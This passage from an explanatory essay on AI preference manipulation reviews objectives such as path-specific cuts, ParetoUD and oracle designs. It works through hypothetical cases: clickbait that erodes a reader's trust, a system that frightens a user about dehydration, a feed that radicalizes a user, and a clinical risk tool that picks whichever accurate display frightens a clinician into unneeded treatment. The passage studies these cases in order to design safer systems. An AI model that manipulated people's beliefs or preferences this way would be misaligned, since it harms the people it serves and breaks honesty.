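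Scoring by natural shifts is similar to path-specific objectives and to the penalty on preference change. It protects Bob but fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious without the AI's influence. The objective therefore scores every step by an ambitious man's preferences, which leads the AI to push Derek into a life he hates.

The reader's case is worse because cutting the path through her preferences itself causes the harm. Without the system's influence she would have gone on trusting headlines, so the objective scores each piece of clickbait as though she still did. Suppose an honest story is worth 5 and clickbait 8 while she trusts headlines, and anything is worth 1 once she is disillusioned. Over ten steps, the objective credits clickbait with 80 points and news with 50, but she actually gets only 17 from the clickbait, 8 from the first piece and 1 from each of the other nine. A system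 that could gain or lose through her preferences would have had a reason to avoid ruining her trust. Cutting the path removed that reason along with the incentive to manipulate her.

Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid unwanted influence in all three cases, and they do so by always choosing the default action. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") considers only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and picks one that no other policy in that group improves on. Carroll and colleagues think that if no useful policy passes this test, the designers should reconsider building the system.

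ParetoUD is not always so cautious. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the frightened Charlie is anxious and still misses his target, and he rates his new situation at −5, where the original Charlie rated his at −1. The anxiety seems to lower his score whatever the system does, so it cancels out when he compares policies. Carroll and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess. It suggests that a policy can leave a person worse off even when all their possible selves prefer it, because none of those selves scores the move from one self to another.

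The privileged objective, in which the designer decides which preferences count, has no flaw if the designer chooses correctly. But no single choice will suit everything people use a general chatbot for. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will settle which preferences should count, though they are cautiously optimistic about what can be done in practice. People help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count, and societies hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule is perfect.

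### What a cut leaves out

Removing a system's incentive to influence people does not give it an incentive to protect them. Krueger and colleagues distinguish three approaches: removing the incentive to change people's preferences, prohibiting such changes, and rewarding the system for keeping preferences as they are. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But a feed with no incentive to change its readers' preferences may still radicalize them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also content that would radicalize her, so a feed that only looks for what interests her will find it.

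Protecting the clinician requires an additional term in the objective, such as a penalty or a constraint, and the designers must specify which changes to protect her from. If the ward tool were penalized whenever her beliefs changed, it would be penalized for warning her. Penalizing it for leaving her with a false belief would be better, but the designers could do this only where they knew the truth and could find out what she believed.

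Removing the incentive this way also prevents the system from learning how people use advice. A tool trained only for accuracy would show its true estimate of 30% to a clinician who halves every number, and she would not treat a patient she ought to treat. This would appear repeatedly in the records, but it would not affect the tool's reward. MONA could correct the problem only if the overseer already knew about the halving.

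One compromise is to train the risk estimate for accuracy and use outcomes to train how the screen presents it. If the estimate is 30%, the tool must show 30%, but it may learn that a particular clinician responds better when the screen adds that this is above her usual threshold for treating. This avoids distorting the estimate and still uses what the records show about her.

But presentation can mislead too. Li and Yin changed people's decisions by altering only the explanation beside an unchanged recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design, an oracle that may answer only from a short list, offers some protection because people can check every item in advance. On the ward, the list might hold five accurate ways to display a risk. The tool could no longer invent an explanation, but it could still choose among the five. If the hospital rewarded it for treatments, it would learn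 which accurate display frightens her most and use it for patients who don't need treating.
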